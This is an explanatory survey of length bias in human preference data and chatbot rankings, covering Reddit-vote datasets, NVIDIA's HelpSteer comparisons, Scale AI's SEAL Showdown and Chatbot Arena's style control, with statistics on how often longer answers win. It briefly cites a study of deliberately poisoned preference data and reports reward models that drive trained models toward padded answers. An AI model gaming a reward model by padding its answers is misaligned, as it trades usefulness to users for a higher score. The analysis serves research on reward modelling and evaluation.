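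In one post on the cooking subreddit, someone has been using tweezers to take apart 10 pounds of raspberries, down to the seeds. A comment of about 60 words suggests an enzyme that breaks down cellulose. Another, of about 75 words, says that raspberry stains fade from a dress, which does not help with the question.

Comparing the two scores directly would be misleading, because a comment posted earlier has had longer to collect votes. Suppose the enzyme comment appeared at 9:00 and has 40 points, while the stain comment appeared at 11:00 and has 25. The two extra hours could explain the difference, so the pair stays out of the dataset. If the stain comment has the 40 points instead, it has overcome a late start, and the dataset records it as preferred. The rule is that the higher-scored comment must not be the earlier one. (One line of Stanford's description has the condition the wrong way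 round, but the dataset also lists how many seconds later the preferred comment appeared, and that number is never negative.)

The rule removes the advantage of being early, but votes can also influence later votes. Reddit scores are public, and Stanford warns that a high score attracts more upvotes, so a comment that gets a few quick votes may pull ahead of an equally good one. Stanford also notes that people voting without seeing the scores might have expressed different preferences.

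The label also does not record how far apart the scores were. A comment with 3 points is marked as preferred over one with 2, and a comment with 300 gets the same label over one with 20. Stanford suggests training only on pairs in which one score is, for example, at least twice the other.

### How often the longer comment won

*Best-of-Venom* (2024), a study of deliberately corrupted preference data, found that the longer comment was preferred in 62.3% of uncorrupted SHP pairs. For HH-RLHF it found 58.9%, well above the 52.4% that Hauptvogel and colleagues found. The 43,835 HH-RLHF training pairs in *Best-of-Venom* match the size of Anthropic's first batch of helpful comparisons, so the study appears to have used only that batch and left out the harmless pairs, in which the chosen reply tends to be shorter.

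SteamSHP-XL, a reward model that Stanford trained on SHP and Anthropic's helpful data, correctly predicts 72.8% of SHP's test labels, which is 22.8 points better than chance. Predicting from length alone is 12.3 points better than chance, more than half the model's margin.

Accuracy makes length look more informative than it is, however. The paper that Stanford asks users of SHP to cite, by Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, measures how much an input reduces a predictor's uncertainty about the label:

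usable information = H(label) − H(label given the input)

H is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the best predictor of a given type assigns to the correct label. Ethayarajh and colleagues applied the measure to other data, such as sentences labelled for grammar, but it also works for length. Without any input, the best predictor gives either SHP label a 50% chance, so H is 1 bit. A predictor that always gives the longer comment a 62.3% chance of being preferred lowers H to 0.956 bits, a gain of 0.044. One that is right 72.8% of the time, and always assigns its choice that probability, gains 0.156 bits.

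Length provides a little over a quarter as much information as the reward model. This share is smaller than length's share of the advantage over chance because information grows roughly with the square of that advantage. The calculation is rough, since both predictors could provide more information if their confidence varied between pairs.

The 62.3% is also hard to compare with OpenAI's figures of 54% to 57% for summaries of Reddit posts. Those figures describe the choices of single raters, whereas an SHP label combines many votes, which amplifies a weak tendency. If nine people independently compared two answers and each had a 55% chance of choosing the longer one, the majority would choose it 62% of the time. Reddit users vote on comments one at a time and can see the scores, so the example shows only that a weak individual tendency could produce a figure close to 62.3%.

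The number of pairs overstates the evidence, because a single long, popular comment can beat several others and count as a success for the length rule each time. *Best-of-Venom* counts 348,718 training pairs from 38,984 posts, about nine per post.

### Mean lengths and differences between subreddits

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that preferred comments were longer on average in a version of SHP with 93,301 pairs. Other researchers had prepared that version by removing pairs with similar scores, so it over-represents clear wins. Liu and colleagues chart the lengths but do not give the averages. Their chart also has more rejected than preferred comments in the shortest group, similar to how OpenAI's raters disliked very short summaries.

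Stanford gives only a maximum length, about 10,100 tokens. It advises developers to skip any example still over 512 tokens after they shorten the post, because training failed on longer inputs. A reward model trained this way never learns how voters respond to the longest comments. If it has learned that longer is better, it may keep rewarding length well beyond its training range.

Stanford's description does not break length down by subreddit. Four of the 18 subreddits (engineering, cooking, baking and Change My View, where people invite others to argue against their opinions) supply just over half of the pairs, while the history subreddit supplies less than 1%. Even an unusually strong preference for long answers among history readers would therefore barely change the overall 62.3%.

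Reddit voters may well have a preference about length. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) studied votes in 45 subreddits, using a different collection of Reddit data. It used a large language model to rewrite comments to be more or less verbose while keeping their meaning, then trained a small model on the results to recognise verbosity. It did the same for 18 other attributes, including humour and empathy, then trained a model to predict votes and examined how much weight that model gave each attribute. Verbosity mattered most in scholarly communities such as AskHistorians, sarcasm in communities built around conflict, and empathy in support groups.

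Li and colleagues found that highly weighted attributes generally went with higher scores, although a high weight alone does not mean that voters like an attribute. The rewriting separates wordiness from content better than a word count does. But real comments differ in both, so the votes cannot show that AskHistorians readers would prefer the same answer in more words.

Stanford's tests also suggest that voters in different subreddits reward different things. Accuracy ranged from 65% to 80% between subreddits, and a model trained on cooking questions did poorly on questions about cars. If voters everywhere simply preferred longer answers, a model that learned this from one subreddit should have been able to apply it to another.

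### Why longer comments might win

Part of the 62.3% could come from the timing rule. Long comments take longer to write, so they may tend to appear later, and the rule always labels the later comment as preferred. For example, if voters ignored length but the later comment was longer in 60% of pairs, always picking the longer comment would match the label 60% of the time.

Researchers could test this on the pairs that the rule discards because the earlier comment won. If voters were indifferent to length, the longer comment would win only 40% of those pairs. If it won more than half of them as well, timing could not be the whole explanation. Later comments may also usually be shorter, in which case the 62.3% understates how much voters like length.

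Expertise may also explain why voters prefer longer comments. An engineer who knows the subject can explain why a part fails and what to use instead, while somebody guessing has less to write. Voters who prefer the engineer's comment are rewarding knowledge that also makes the comment longer. Stiennon and colleagues could limit the effect of such differences by comparing two summaries from the same model, but the two comments in an SHP pair normally come from different people. Votes also don't show that the longer comment is correct, and Stanford points out that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one and that most comments cite no sources.

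Voters may also reward visible effort without checking whether the extra detail is useful. That would be a length bias in the strict sense, but votes alone do not show whether voters are doing this or prefer thorough answers.

Voters received no instructions, but a subreddit's rules can still affect their votes. AskHistorians, for example, is heavily moderated and expects answers to include citations. Moderators who remove thin answers change which comments voters can compare, and regular readers may come to share the moderators' standards.

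Writers also respond to votes, though not necessarily by writing more. *Averaging Gone Wrong* (2016) found that Reddit comments were getting shorter over time and mentions a theory, popular among users, that several short comments earn more votes than one long comment that takes the same effort. The study did not test this theory. The theory is compatible with SHP's figures, because a long comment could usually get more votes than a short one and still get fewer than three short ones combined.

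### Jokes and informal answers

Reddit voters also reward qualities that have little to do with thoroughness. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for recurring differences between paired comments in *SHP-2*, a larger successor to SHP. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks text into a small number of features, and had a language model describe each feature. They estimated how each feature affected a comment's chance of winning against another of equal length.

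Informal language or slang raised the win rate by 7 percentage points, and answering with a joke or one-liner instead of detailed guidance raised it by 3. Raters in HH-RLHF, by contrast, disliked flippant jokes. The 3-point gain means that a joke does slightly better than its length would predict. Jokes are usually short, so they may still lose to longer, serious answers.

Concise, direct advice gained 31 points and a long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote gained 29, so voters reward more than one kind of answer. But the descriptions are imprecise. A feature described as detailed responses of several sentences lost 10 points, even though it sounds much like the long explanation. Movva and colleagues included length only as a control, so they report no separate effect for it.

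Researchers who use SHP to judge chatbots may build these preferences into their evaluations. For example, *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains models on four SHP subreddits and measures their quality with the smaller version of SteamSHP. If SteamSHP has learned to favour length, a model could score higher by writing more.

### Votes on Stack Exchange

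*SHP-2* applies the timing rule to both Reddit and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and contains 4.8 million preferences in 129 subject areas. The longer answer also tends to win on Stack Exchange, in 59.6% of the pairs that Singhal and colleagues used.

Research on Stack Exchange gives more direct evidence that voters take shortcuts. In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) analysed 250 of its communities and concluded that users rely on simple cues instead of evaluating every answer. These cues included an answer's place in the list and how much screen space it takes up, which depends largely on its length. Voters were also more likely to choose the same answer after the asker had accepted it than before.

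The cues mattered more when a question had more answers. SHP draws on up to 50 comments per post, so its voters also had good reason to use shortcuts. However, an answer that takes up more of the screen may also be more complete, and a study of existing votes cannot fully separate the effect of size from that of completeness.

An experiment can separate an answer's quality from its position. In *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019), workers on Mechanical Turk chose the best answer to real questions from a Stack Exchange forum for people learning English. A slight change in an answer's position could raise the probability that workers chose it by up to 30%, compared with a random order. SHP's timing rule does not correct for position, because a later comment can still appear higher on the page.

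## Comparisons bought from annotation vendors

Leading AI developers mostly buy their comparisons from companies that recruit and manage raters, and they seldom publish what they bought. Lambert describes a small contract as costing about $500,000 and lasting about six weeks. The developer and the vendor agree on detailed instructions, and the vendor delivers data in weekly batches. The developer expects to discard more of the early batches than the later ones. Standard contract terms often forbid the developer from releasing the data.

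Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 models. The replies averaged 234 tokens, compared with 88 in the helpful part of HH-RLHF. Meta's paper does not give separate averages for chosen and rejected replies, so outsiders cannot tell whether annotators tended to prefer the longer reply.

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) report in *HelpSteer* that the largest Llama 2 chat model's answers to the MT-Bench questions averaged 1,351 characters. Answers from a model they fine-tuned from the same starting point, on conversations from the volunteer project Open Assistant, averaged 604. A length preference in Meta's comparisons could explain the difference, but so could the 27,540 example answers Meta used for supervised fine-tuning, which are also private.

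### Rating verbosity separately from helpfulness

The best public examples of vendor data are several datasets that NVIDIA bought and released. Zhilin Wang is the first author of all four papers about them.

The first dataset, HelpSteer, contains scores rather than comparisons. About 200 American raters, hired through the vendor Scale AI, scored 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues wanted separate scores because a model trained only on overall preferences may learn to favor answers just for being long.

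Raters scored verbosity relative to what the user would expect, so two answers of the same length can get different scores. For a yes-or-no question, "yes" is succinct, while an answer that restates the question and explains itself is verbose. The score measures the amount of detail separately from helpfulness. Raters were to give a high score whether the extra length came from repetition or useful detail, so a high score is not a criticism.

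In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise with about 1,000 American raters from Scale AI, at least three of whom rated each answer.

| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 37,120 | 21,362 |
| Mean length | 497 characters | 1,493 characters |
| Mean verbosity score | 1.53 | 2.00 |
| Correlation of helpfulness with verbosity score | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Correlation of helpfulness with measured length | 0.20 | 0.08 |
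| Correlation of helpfulness with correctness score | 0.85 | 0.94 |

Measured length accounts for about 4% of the variation in helpfulness in HelpSteer and less than 1% in HelpSteer2. If the same correlations held for the differences between two answers to one prompt, and those differences were normally distributed, the longer answer would be more helpful about 56% of the time in HelpSteer and 53% in HelpSteer2.

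Wang and colleagues conclude that verbosity influenced raters less in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer. That may be right, but the prompts and answers also changed. Many HelpSteer prompts included a long document to summarize or search, whereas most HelpSteer2 prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. One model wrote all the HelpSteer answers, while several generations of models and a few people wrote those in HelpSteer2.

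The answers also tripled in length. An extra sentence is more likely to add something missing from a 500-character answer than from a 1,500-character one. The same raters could therefore have shown a weaker length preference in HelpSteer2 without changing their standards.

Neither correlation measures length bias. Wang and colleagues came closer to measuring it with a regression on HelpSteer, in which the other four scores together explained 73% of the variation in helpfulness. Verbosity's contribution was statistically significant, but they did not report its size.

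### Telling raters to prefer the shorter answer

Scale AI's raters also compared the two HelpSteer2 answers to each prompt, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released the results. NVIDIA told the raters to consider first whether an answer followed the prompt's instructions, then its correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. It also told them to penalize unnecessary verbosity and irrelevant extras, and to prefer the shorter answer if the two tied on everything else.

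The worked examples that NVIDIA gave raters are more favourable to long answers. In one, two correct answers explain photosynthesis and how plants adapt to changes in light. NVIDIA marks the answer of about 250 words as slightly better than the one of about 120 because of its formatting and additional facts. In another, on renewable energy, the slightly longer answer also wins because it has more information. In a third, the longer answer loses, but only because it ignores an instruction to use lower-case letters and gets facts about respiration wrong. A rater who learned from these examples would favour the shorter answer in a tie, but would prefer the longer one if it had a few more facts.

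Raters explained their choices in writing. A language model classified 61% of the explanations as discussing correctness or completeness and 24% as discussing verbosity or succinctness. Keyword counts are less reliable. Wang and colleagues found words about verbosity in 4% of the explanations, but the paper on the next dataset reports 47% for the same data and word list.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is much larger, with 40,476 comparisons between answers from 17 models. Three to five people rated each comparison, and more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI supplied the raters for general questions, science and code, and a second vendor, Translated, supplied those for 13 languages other than English. Science raters needed a relevant degree, and code raters needed software engineering experience.

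NVIDIA now told raters that length should usually not directly affect their choice. They were to count irrelevant detail against an answer's clarity and missing information against its correctness. If two answers were tied, raters were still to choose the shorter one.

Chosen answers were nevertheless longer on average in all four parts of the dataset. Wang and colleagues do not report how often the longer answer won, but their means and standard deviations allow a rough estimate like the one for OpenAI's summaries.

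| Part | Vendor | Chosen (mean characters) | Rejected (mean characters) | Difference | Longer answer wins (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Scale AI | 1,803 | 1,659 | +8.7% | 53–54% |
| Science | Scale AI | 1,785 | 1,614 | +10.6% | 54–56% |
| Code | Scale AI | 2,285 | 1,914 | +19.4% | 59–62% |
| Multilingual | Translated | 1,130 | 1,091 | +3.6% | about 51% |

The lower estimates assume no correlation between the lengths of the two answers in a pair. The higher ones assume a correlation of 0.5, which is probably more realistic because both answers respond to the same prompt.

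The large difference for code may come partly from NVIDIA's instructions, which asked these raters to check whether the code had enough comments for a reader to follow it. Comments add characters, so following the instructions could lead raters to prefer longer answers.

The small difference in the multilingual part is harder to explain. Its prompts came from the same collection of shared ChatGPT conversations as the code prompts, so the source of the prompts is not the reason. But the vendor, raters, languages and tasks all differ at once. Wang and colleagues noticed that Translated's raters more often called an answer only slightly better, and they suggest that Scale AI may train its raters to make stronger judgements. Presentation still mattered to the multilingual raters, whose chosen answers had 77% more bold text than the rejected ones, a bigger gap than in any other part.

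### What models learned from the bought comparisons

NVIDIA trained one reward model on the three English parts and another on the multilingual part, then tested both on pairs in which one answer was correct and the other contained a planted error. When both answers were concise, each model preferred the correct one about 85% of the time. When the incorrect answer was wordy, the English model's accuracy fell to 60%, while the multilingual model's fell only to 78%. The English model therefore has a substantial length bias, even though NVIDIA told the raters to prefer the shorter answer in a tie.

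Reinforcement learning widened the gap. Wang and colleagues started from a Llama 3.3 model whose answers to the MT-Bench questions averaged 1,828 characters. Training with the English reward model raised that average to 6,920. The average was almost unchanged at 1,830 with the multilingual reward model, and rose to 2,310 with a reward model from the HelpSteer2 project. However, the version trained with the English reward model had taken 430 training steps at a lower learning rate, while the other two had taken 90 and 100.

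One prompt is a request for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music in plain text. The original model gives a tune and a short explanation. After training with the English reward model, it adds a guide to the notation, a list of software that can play the tune and tips for composing another. Wang and colleagues defend such additions, arguing that a reader can skip them more easily than ask for them. They also point out that NVIDIA did not select the raters of general questions for expertise, so many may have been beginners who welcomed the explanations.

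### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI also collects comparisons for itself. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a public ranking of chatbots based on choices made by users of the company's own chat application. Users talk to whichever model they like, and the application occasionally offers to show that model's next answer beside one from another model, with both names hidden. The user then picks one or marks both as good or both as bad.

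These users differ from the general public. Scale AI verifies them and allows each person one account, and 89% have been to college. The company does not say whether it pays them or tells them how to judge answers. It classifies their education from their résumés, which suggests that many may have signed up to work for it.

The answer on the left won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. If the side of the screen makes no difference, the longer answer wins more than three times as often as the shorter one with that gap, and the remaining 13% of comparisons are ties. But 2,000 tokens is a large gap, roughly 1,500 words. If the log-odds of winning grow in proportion to the gap, an answer that is 200 tokens longer would win only about 53% of the comparisons that have a winner.

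Those win rates do not account for which models wrote the answers. For its ranking, Scale AI uses a regression that does, and that also controls for three features of presentation:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A's model − strength of B's model + γ₁ × difference in tokens + γ₂ × difference in Markdown elements + γ₃ × difference in loading time

Markdown elements are formatting such as headings and lists. The regression also has terms for position on the screen and for which model the user was already talking to.

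Scale AI reports that users prefer longer answers after these adjustments, but it does not publish γ₁ or describe any rescaling of the length difference. Chatbot Arena publishes a coefficient for a normalized difference. Without rescaling, 100 extra tokens count as much when added to a 2,000-token answer as when added to a 50-token answer. Stiennon and colleagues avoided this by using the ratio of the lengths.

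The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers, and they lost the most in the ranking when Scale AI controlled for length.

| Model | No control | Length only | All three controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Models can share a rank because Scale AI counts one model as better than another only if the confidence intervals of their scores do not overlap. A small change in score can therefore move a model several places.

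Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may have taken the wait as a sign of deeper thought. However, long answers usually take longer to load, so the regression has to separate the effects of two correlated features. The regression also has no term for completeness, so controlling for length may have removed some of the advantage that Gemini's long answers gained by covering more. Scale AI acknowledges that unmeasured factors could explain the apparent effects of style.

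Scale AI is the best source on its own method, but it has a commercial interest in the result. It sells training data to AI developers and stands to gain if they want to climb its ranking. It refuses to share with outsiders the comparisons behind the ranking, or similar ones less than 60 days old. This makes it harder for developers to train for the ranking, but it also prevents outsiders from estimating γ₁. Scale AI remains free to sell similar data once it is 60 days old.

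### Are paid raters less drawn to length?

Paid, instructed raters appear at first sight to rely less on length than volunteers do, perhaps because they read more carefully. The longer text won 54% to 57% of the time when OpenAI's trained raters compared summaries of Reddit posts, and an estimated 51% to 56% of the time in three of the four parts of HelpSteer3-Preference. In SHP, where unpaid Reddit users voted, it won 62.3% of the time.

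However, the comparison overstates how much more the Reddit voters favored longer answers than the paid raters did. SHP's labels combine many votes, which amplifies a weak preference, and the timing rule may have raised the SHP figure further. The two groups also rated different kinds of answers. The paid software engineers who rated code preferred the longer answer an estimated 59% to 62% of the time, about as often as the Reddit voters.

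In a fairer test, reported in the first HelpSteer paper, Wang and colleagues used DPO to train the same SFT model separately on two sets of comparisons, with the same settings. The model's answers averaged 604 characters before DPO. They grew to 835 with the volunteers' comparisons from Open Assistant and to 788 with HH-RLHF, whose comparisons came mostly from paid crowdworkers. The difference is small, and the harmlessness portion of HH-RLHF, where annotators tend to prefer shorter replies, could account for it.

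Instructions to annotators have had mixed success in limiting the preference for longer answers. NVIDIA's tie-breaking rule did not stop longer answers from winning more often, and its request for comments in code probably favored them. NVIDIA also kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair, but this may not help either, because it removes careless raters but would preserve a preference for length that most raters share.

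This evidence does not show that paying or instructing raters weakens their preference for longer answers. In a convincing test, paid raters and volunteers would judge the same pairs, and only half of each group would receive instructions about length.

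## Chatbot Arena votes and style control

Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking of chatbots, also relies on people's votes between two unnamed models. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023 as part of a group called LMSYS. It later became a company, LMArena, which is now called Arena.

Models of very different strength compete in Chatbot Arena, so some longer answers may win only because a stronger model wrote them. In August 2024, LMSYS introduced style control, which estimates each model's strength while adjusting for the length and formatting of its answers.

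### How visitors vote

A visitor types a prompt, and two randomly chosen models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for one of them, calls a tie or marks both as bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote.

Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, so they know what they wanted, while a hired rater has to guess. They may still be unable to tell whether an answer is correct. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) describes them as a community of model enthusiasts, whose tastes may differ from those of ordinary users.

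LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* accompanied the release of about 140,000 votes from April to July 2025. About 26% of recent prompts involved coding, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics. Just over half were in English.

Since May 2025, visitors have also been able to continue a conversation after voting, with two newly drawn models that both receive the winning answer as context. About 70% of votes are the first in their session. In later votes, the context will tend to include a long answer if the visitor prefers long answers, which may affect the length of the new answers.

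Arena discards some votes before it calculates scores. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, removing repeated prompts cuts about 10% of votes, and under 4% come from conversations in which the visitor tried to find out which model was answering. Since September 2025, Arena has also dropped users whose voting patterns look arbitrary. None of these filters would remove a careful voter who prefers long answers.

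### From votes to scores

The site first used Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a switch to the Bradley-Terry model, because standard Elo assumes that a player's ability changes over time. The ability of a fixed version of a chatbot does not change between votes, so one can fit the model to all the votes at once and ignore their order.

The formula is the one that turns the scores of two answers into a probability when developers train a reward model. Here the scores belong to whole models:

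log-odds that A wins = ln 10 × (score of A − score of B) / 400

The fitted scores are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable. The 400 and the ln 10 only put the scores on the chess rating scale, a step that LMArena's *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* calls cosmetic. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

### Adding length and formatting

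LMSYS explained the correction in LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, which opens by asking why GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. It adds four terms to the regression:

log-odds that A wins = ln 10 × (score of A − score of B) / 400 + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × headers + γ₃ × bold + γ₄ × lists

Length means the number of tokens. The other three terms count headers, passages in bold and lists. Each enters as a relative difference between the two answers, which for length is

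(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

LMSYS uses an example to explain why it divides the difference in length between two answers by their combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens are about equally long, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens are very different in length, although the gap in each pair is 20 tokens. The formula gives 0.02 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second.

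An answer twice as long as its rival always scores 1/3, and one three times as long scores 1/2. The measure can never exceed 1. For similar lengths it is almost exactly half the logarithm of their ratio, so it behaves like the length term that Stiennon and colleagues used for summaries. For very unequal lengths it flattens out, whereas the logarithm keeps growing. (Length-controlled AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, also flattens large gaps, but it starts from the difference in length rather than the ratio.)

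The regression can separate length from strength because the same models are compared on many prompts, and the difference in length between their answers varies. Suppose model A usually beats model B, and wins more often when its answer is longer. The regression attributes the steady part of A's advantage to A's score and the part that varies with length to γ₁.

### How large the length effect is

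LMSYS fitted the regression with all four terms, with length alone and with formatting alone.

| Terms in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

Length is the dominant factor. Adding the formatting terms lowers its coefficient by only 7%, from 0.267 to 0.249, while adding length cuts the sum of the three formatting coefficients from 0.211 to 0.074. Most of the apparent preference for lists and bold type is therefore associated with a preference for longer answers.

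To interpret 0.249, one needs to know its unit. LMSYS writes only that it normalizes each difference. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, describe a smaller voting site with ratings fitted in the same way, and they specify that the coefficients apply to standardized differences, meaning differences measured in standard deviations. (This is not the Huang whose team rebuilt OpenAI's summarization project.)

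With that unit, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, from an equally strong model and with similar formatting, has a chance of winning of

1 / (1 + exp(−0.249)) = 56%

The same advantage would equal about 43 points on the Arena scale. For lists, a lead of one standard deviation raises the chance of winning to only 50.8%.

LMSYS does not report the size of the standard deviation, so the effect of doubling an answer's length is uncertain. If the standard deviation is between 0.25 and 0.5, doubling the length raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to between 54% and 58%. If it is 1/3, doubling the length is a change of one standard deviation, an answer ten times as long as its opponent would win 65% of the time, and length alone could not raise the chance of winning above 68%.

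The coefficient also gives a rough length-heuristic accuracy. If the standardized differences are approximately normal, the longer answer should win about 55% of the time when the two models are equally strong and format their answers similarly. If Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, as Huang and colleagues do, ties pull the coefficient towards zero, so the figure would be slightly higher among votes with a clear winner.

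This 55% estimate is for evenly matched models. The share of all Arena votes that went to the longer answer could be much higher if stronger models also wrote more.

### Which models moved

A large coefficient changes the ranking only if models differ in the length of their answers. The table shows LMSYS's overall ranks for seven models under each version of the regression.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | All four |
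|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 11 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Controlling for length alone drops Grok-2-mini from 6th to 15th, so length explains much of its original position. Length explains less about the two cases that prompted the post. Controlling for it moves GPT-4o-mini only from 6th to 8th and Claude 3 Opus only from 16th to 14th, while controlling for formatting alone moves them five and eight places, respectively.

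That seems odd, since the formatting coefficients are small. One reason is that the formatting terms pick up part of the effect of length when length is left out. Another is that a few points can move a model several places, as in Scale AI's ranking. Claude 3 Opus shared 16th place with three other models. In the full regression, a model one standard deviation below its rivals on lists, headers and bold type would gain about 13 points from those terms.

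LMSYS also overstates one change. Its introduction lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that "rise substantially", but the model stays 6th overall with all four terms. It does climb from 4th to 3rd on hard prompts, which LMSYS ranks separately.

Length affects Claude 3 Opus's rank more in that category. Controlling for length alone raises it from 14th to 7th, and controlling for formatting as well doesn't change its rank further. Controlling for length alone lowers Grok-2-mini from 5th to 12th and GPT-4o-mini from 4th to 7th. The effect of length on rank therefore depends on the prompts as well as the model.

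### Quality that comes with length

LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational. It compared answers that already differed in length and may also have differed in quality. It did not vary the length of an answer to measure the effect on votes.

Its example is a model that writes out its steps on a reasoning question, which makes the answer longer and also more likely to be correct. Because the regression has no term for correctness, the length coefficient γ₁ includes the effect of correctness too, and style control lowers models' scores for reasoning well.

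Comparing a model with itself across prompts does not solve this problem. A model may write more than usual when it has more useful content to include, and less when it has misunderstood the request or refuses it. The regression estimates the effect of length partly from such cases, then applies the same estimate to every model. A model whose extra words are useful is therefore marked down as much for each one as a model that pads its answers.

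A style-controlled score also does not predict how well a model would do if a developer told it to be brief, since a shorter answer might leave out what voters liked.

LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials on the effects of length and formatting. Such a trial could randomly show voters a longer or shorter version of the same answer. Its designers would still have to ensure that the longer version added nothing of value, a difficulty Yang and colleagues faced with their lengthened legal documents.

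### Tone and emoji

In April 2025 LMArena tested whether style control had missed other features of style. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added the number of emoji and the tone of the answers to the controls. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the tone of each conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and those with a positive tone did so 59% of the time. But the coefficients for tone were tiny compared with the one for length, at 0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral. When Chen and colleagues left out length and formatting, the gap between those two coefficients grew by more than half, so part of the apparent preference for enthusiasm was a preference for longer or more formatted answers.

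Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which the team attributes to prompts such as "Roast me". A single coefficient for all prompts does not show such cases.

The length coefficient in this regression was 0.238, close to the 0.249 of eight months earlier, despite new models and six more terms. Emoji had almost no effect (−0.004). Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. The team again called its analysis observational and warned that a positive tone might correlate with better answers.

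### Style control as the default

Huang and colleagues report that style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. It still seems to be the default, since LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, an outside tracker, labels the text ranking of 28 October 2026 "style control, default view". Visitors therefore see scores adjusted for length unless they turn style control off.

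In August 2025 Arena made the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, without style control, the default for its ranking of models that search the web. Arena had noticed that style affected votes differently there and wanted to study the difference first. A coefficient estimated on ordinary chat evidently does not apply to every kind of answer.

The latest length coefficient that Arena has published as a number appears to be 0.238, from April 2025. In July 2025, LMArena charted the coefficients over time and described them as fairly stable. Outsiders can calculate newer coefficients, up to July 2025, because the released votes include token and formatting counts and LMArena has published its ranking code as *Arena-Rank*.

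In May 2026 Arena extended the regression again, adding terms for two more effects. It had begun to turn some ordinary chats into comparisons, and it found that these votes favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. The position effect is easier to interpret than the length effect because, if Arena assigns sides at random, an answer's position is unrelated to its quality.

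### Votes in RSI Arena

The most recent detailed figures come from RSI Arena. In September and October 2026, Huang and colleagues gave ten AI agents the same NVIDIA base model, trained only to continue text, and had each agent turn it into an assistant without human help. People then compared the resulting assistants, along with NVIDIA's own finished version, by voting on a site modelled on Chatbot Arena. Some voted at a language model conference in San Francisco and others online.

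In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the 999 votes that had a winner and in which the answers differed in length. Its share depended on the gap:

- When the longer answer was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, it won 57% of the time.
- When it was more than 6.7 times as long, it won 81% of the time.

Each length group contains between 88 and 220 votes, so the 57% could easily be off by seven to ten points. It may not differ from an even split, but the 81% clearly does. The pattern across the full range is what would be expected if length, or something that accompanies it, determined many votes.

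The 72% is well above the 55% estimated for evenly matched models on Chatbot Arena, but it isn't adjusted for which model wrote the answer. Some of the ten models were poor, and those often wrote short answers. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave answers of under 150 characters 21% of the time and came last. The model trained by Muse Spark 1.3 sometimes used its whole limit on hidden reasoning, so the site had to prompt it for a final answer. Voters could have rejected such answers for reasons other than length.

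Huang and colleagues estimated style coefficients separately for each of two rounds of voting.

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, August 2024 | Chatbot Arena, April 2025 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

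By the same rough conversion, a length coefficient of 0.169 means the longer answer would win about 53% of votes between equal models with similar formatting. Differences in model strength and formatting must then explain most of the gap between 53% and 72%. But the estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.036 to 0.370, so the first-round data are not enough to establish that length had any effect of its own.

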